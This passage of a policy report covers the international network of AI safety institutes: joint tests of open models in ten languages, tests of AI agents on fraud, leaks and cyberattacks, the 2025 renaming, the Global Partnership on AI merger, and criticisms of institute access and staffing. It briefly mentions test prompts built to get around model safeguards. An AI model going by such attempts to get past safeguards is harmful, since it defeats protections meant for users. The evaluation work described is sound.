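Two institutes can reach opposite conclusions about whether a model is safe, even when they give it the same questions, if they use different settings or different standards for marking the answers. The Network's first joint exercise tried to find such differences by having several institutes test one of Meta's openly released models.

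Its second exercise, in early 2025, tested two open models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, copyright and attempts to get around safeguards. They compared human reviewers' judgements with those of another AI model used as an automatic marker. Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automatic marker varied by language. An institute that relied on the marker alone could have wrongly concluded that a model was safe.

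A third exercise, published in July 2025, moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks. Agents are harder to compare because they take many steps, and a small difference in their tools or time limits can change the result.

In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The new name describes the joint exercises better than the old one. It also suited an American administration that disliked the word "safety", which may have helped keep the United States in the group. The Network published a best-practice guide in July 2026, but neither its members nor the companies they test are required to follow it.

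The Network's members pay for their own work, so its budget before and after the change cannot be compared in the way the national institutes' budgets can. Its mandate became narrower. Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but someone else has to decide how much danger is acceptable. The joint exercises are not known to have affected any particular release. They are useful because they improve the tests that national institutes can then use on unreleased models.

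### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 to connect governments with experts on responsible AI, data, jobs and innovation. It specialised in AI but was not strictly a safety institute. In July 2024 its members merged it with the AI work of the OECD, which mainly works on economic policy.

The merged partnership kept its name and had 44 member countries. Its experts joined those already advising the OECD, and support centres in Montreal and Paris continued to run projects. The merger reduced duplication, since the OECD already provided the partnership's secretariat and many governments belonged to both. But it also ended the separate structure that had let the partnership set its own priorities.

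Some of the partnership's proposals dealt specifically with safety. In 2023 one of its expert groups proposed requiring companies to supply a reliable tool for detecting a model's output before releasing the model to the public. The EU's AI Act later required developers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. Others had been pressing for similar rules, so it is unclear how much the partnership influenced the Act.

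The merger is weak evidence for dilution, because the partnership had already given little attention to severe risks. The merger does show that a broader organisation can keep a specialist body's people and projects.

### Criticisms and replies

The institutes' access to models depends on the developers' goodwill, and an institute that embarrasses a company may get the next model late or not at all. But cooperation also gets the institutes things a legal order might not, such as models without safeguards and engineers willing to explain them. This suggests keeping access voluntary, with a legal power to require it if cooperation fails. Obernolte has also helped draft a wider bill that would require frontier companies to have a licensed outside auditor, with the American centre overseeing the auditors. As drafted, companies would not have to follow the auditors' advice.

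The institutes also depend on the companies for staff and sometimes money. The American centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon are among the partners in the British institute's £15 million research fund. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. A company might want a competent tester because it takes the risks seriously, or because it prefers voluntary testing by a familiar body to oversight by a regulator.

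Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, defends it as a check on the industry because companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Yet recruiting from the industry is hard to avoid, because few other people have the skills. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told Congress that private companies can easily outbid the government for such people, and suggested bringing experts in for limited periods. That would ease the shortage but increase the number of testers who expect to return to the companies they test. The best protection against this conflict of interest is to publish results, as the British institute still does.

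Narrow membership is a particular problem for the Network. Its founding members did not include India, China or any Latin American country, and Kenya was the only African one. The joint tests in Kiswahili and Telugu partly address this by covering languages that American developers often neglect. But some cooperation is becoming more exclusive. Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October 2026 and plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Secrecy is reasonable when a report describes a usable attack, but it means that Kenya may learn of a danger later than Canada.

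The complaint about everyday harms applies more to the British institute than to the Network, whose joint tests covered privacy and fraud. The British government replied in 2025 that other parts of the science department handled bias and free speech. That department no longer exists in the same form. The government gave online safety and disinformation to an enlarged culture department, but its announcement did not mention bias in AI systems, so critics have more reason than they did in 2025 to ask where that work will go.
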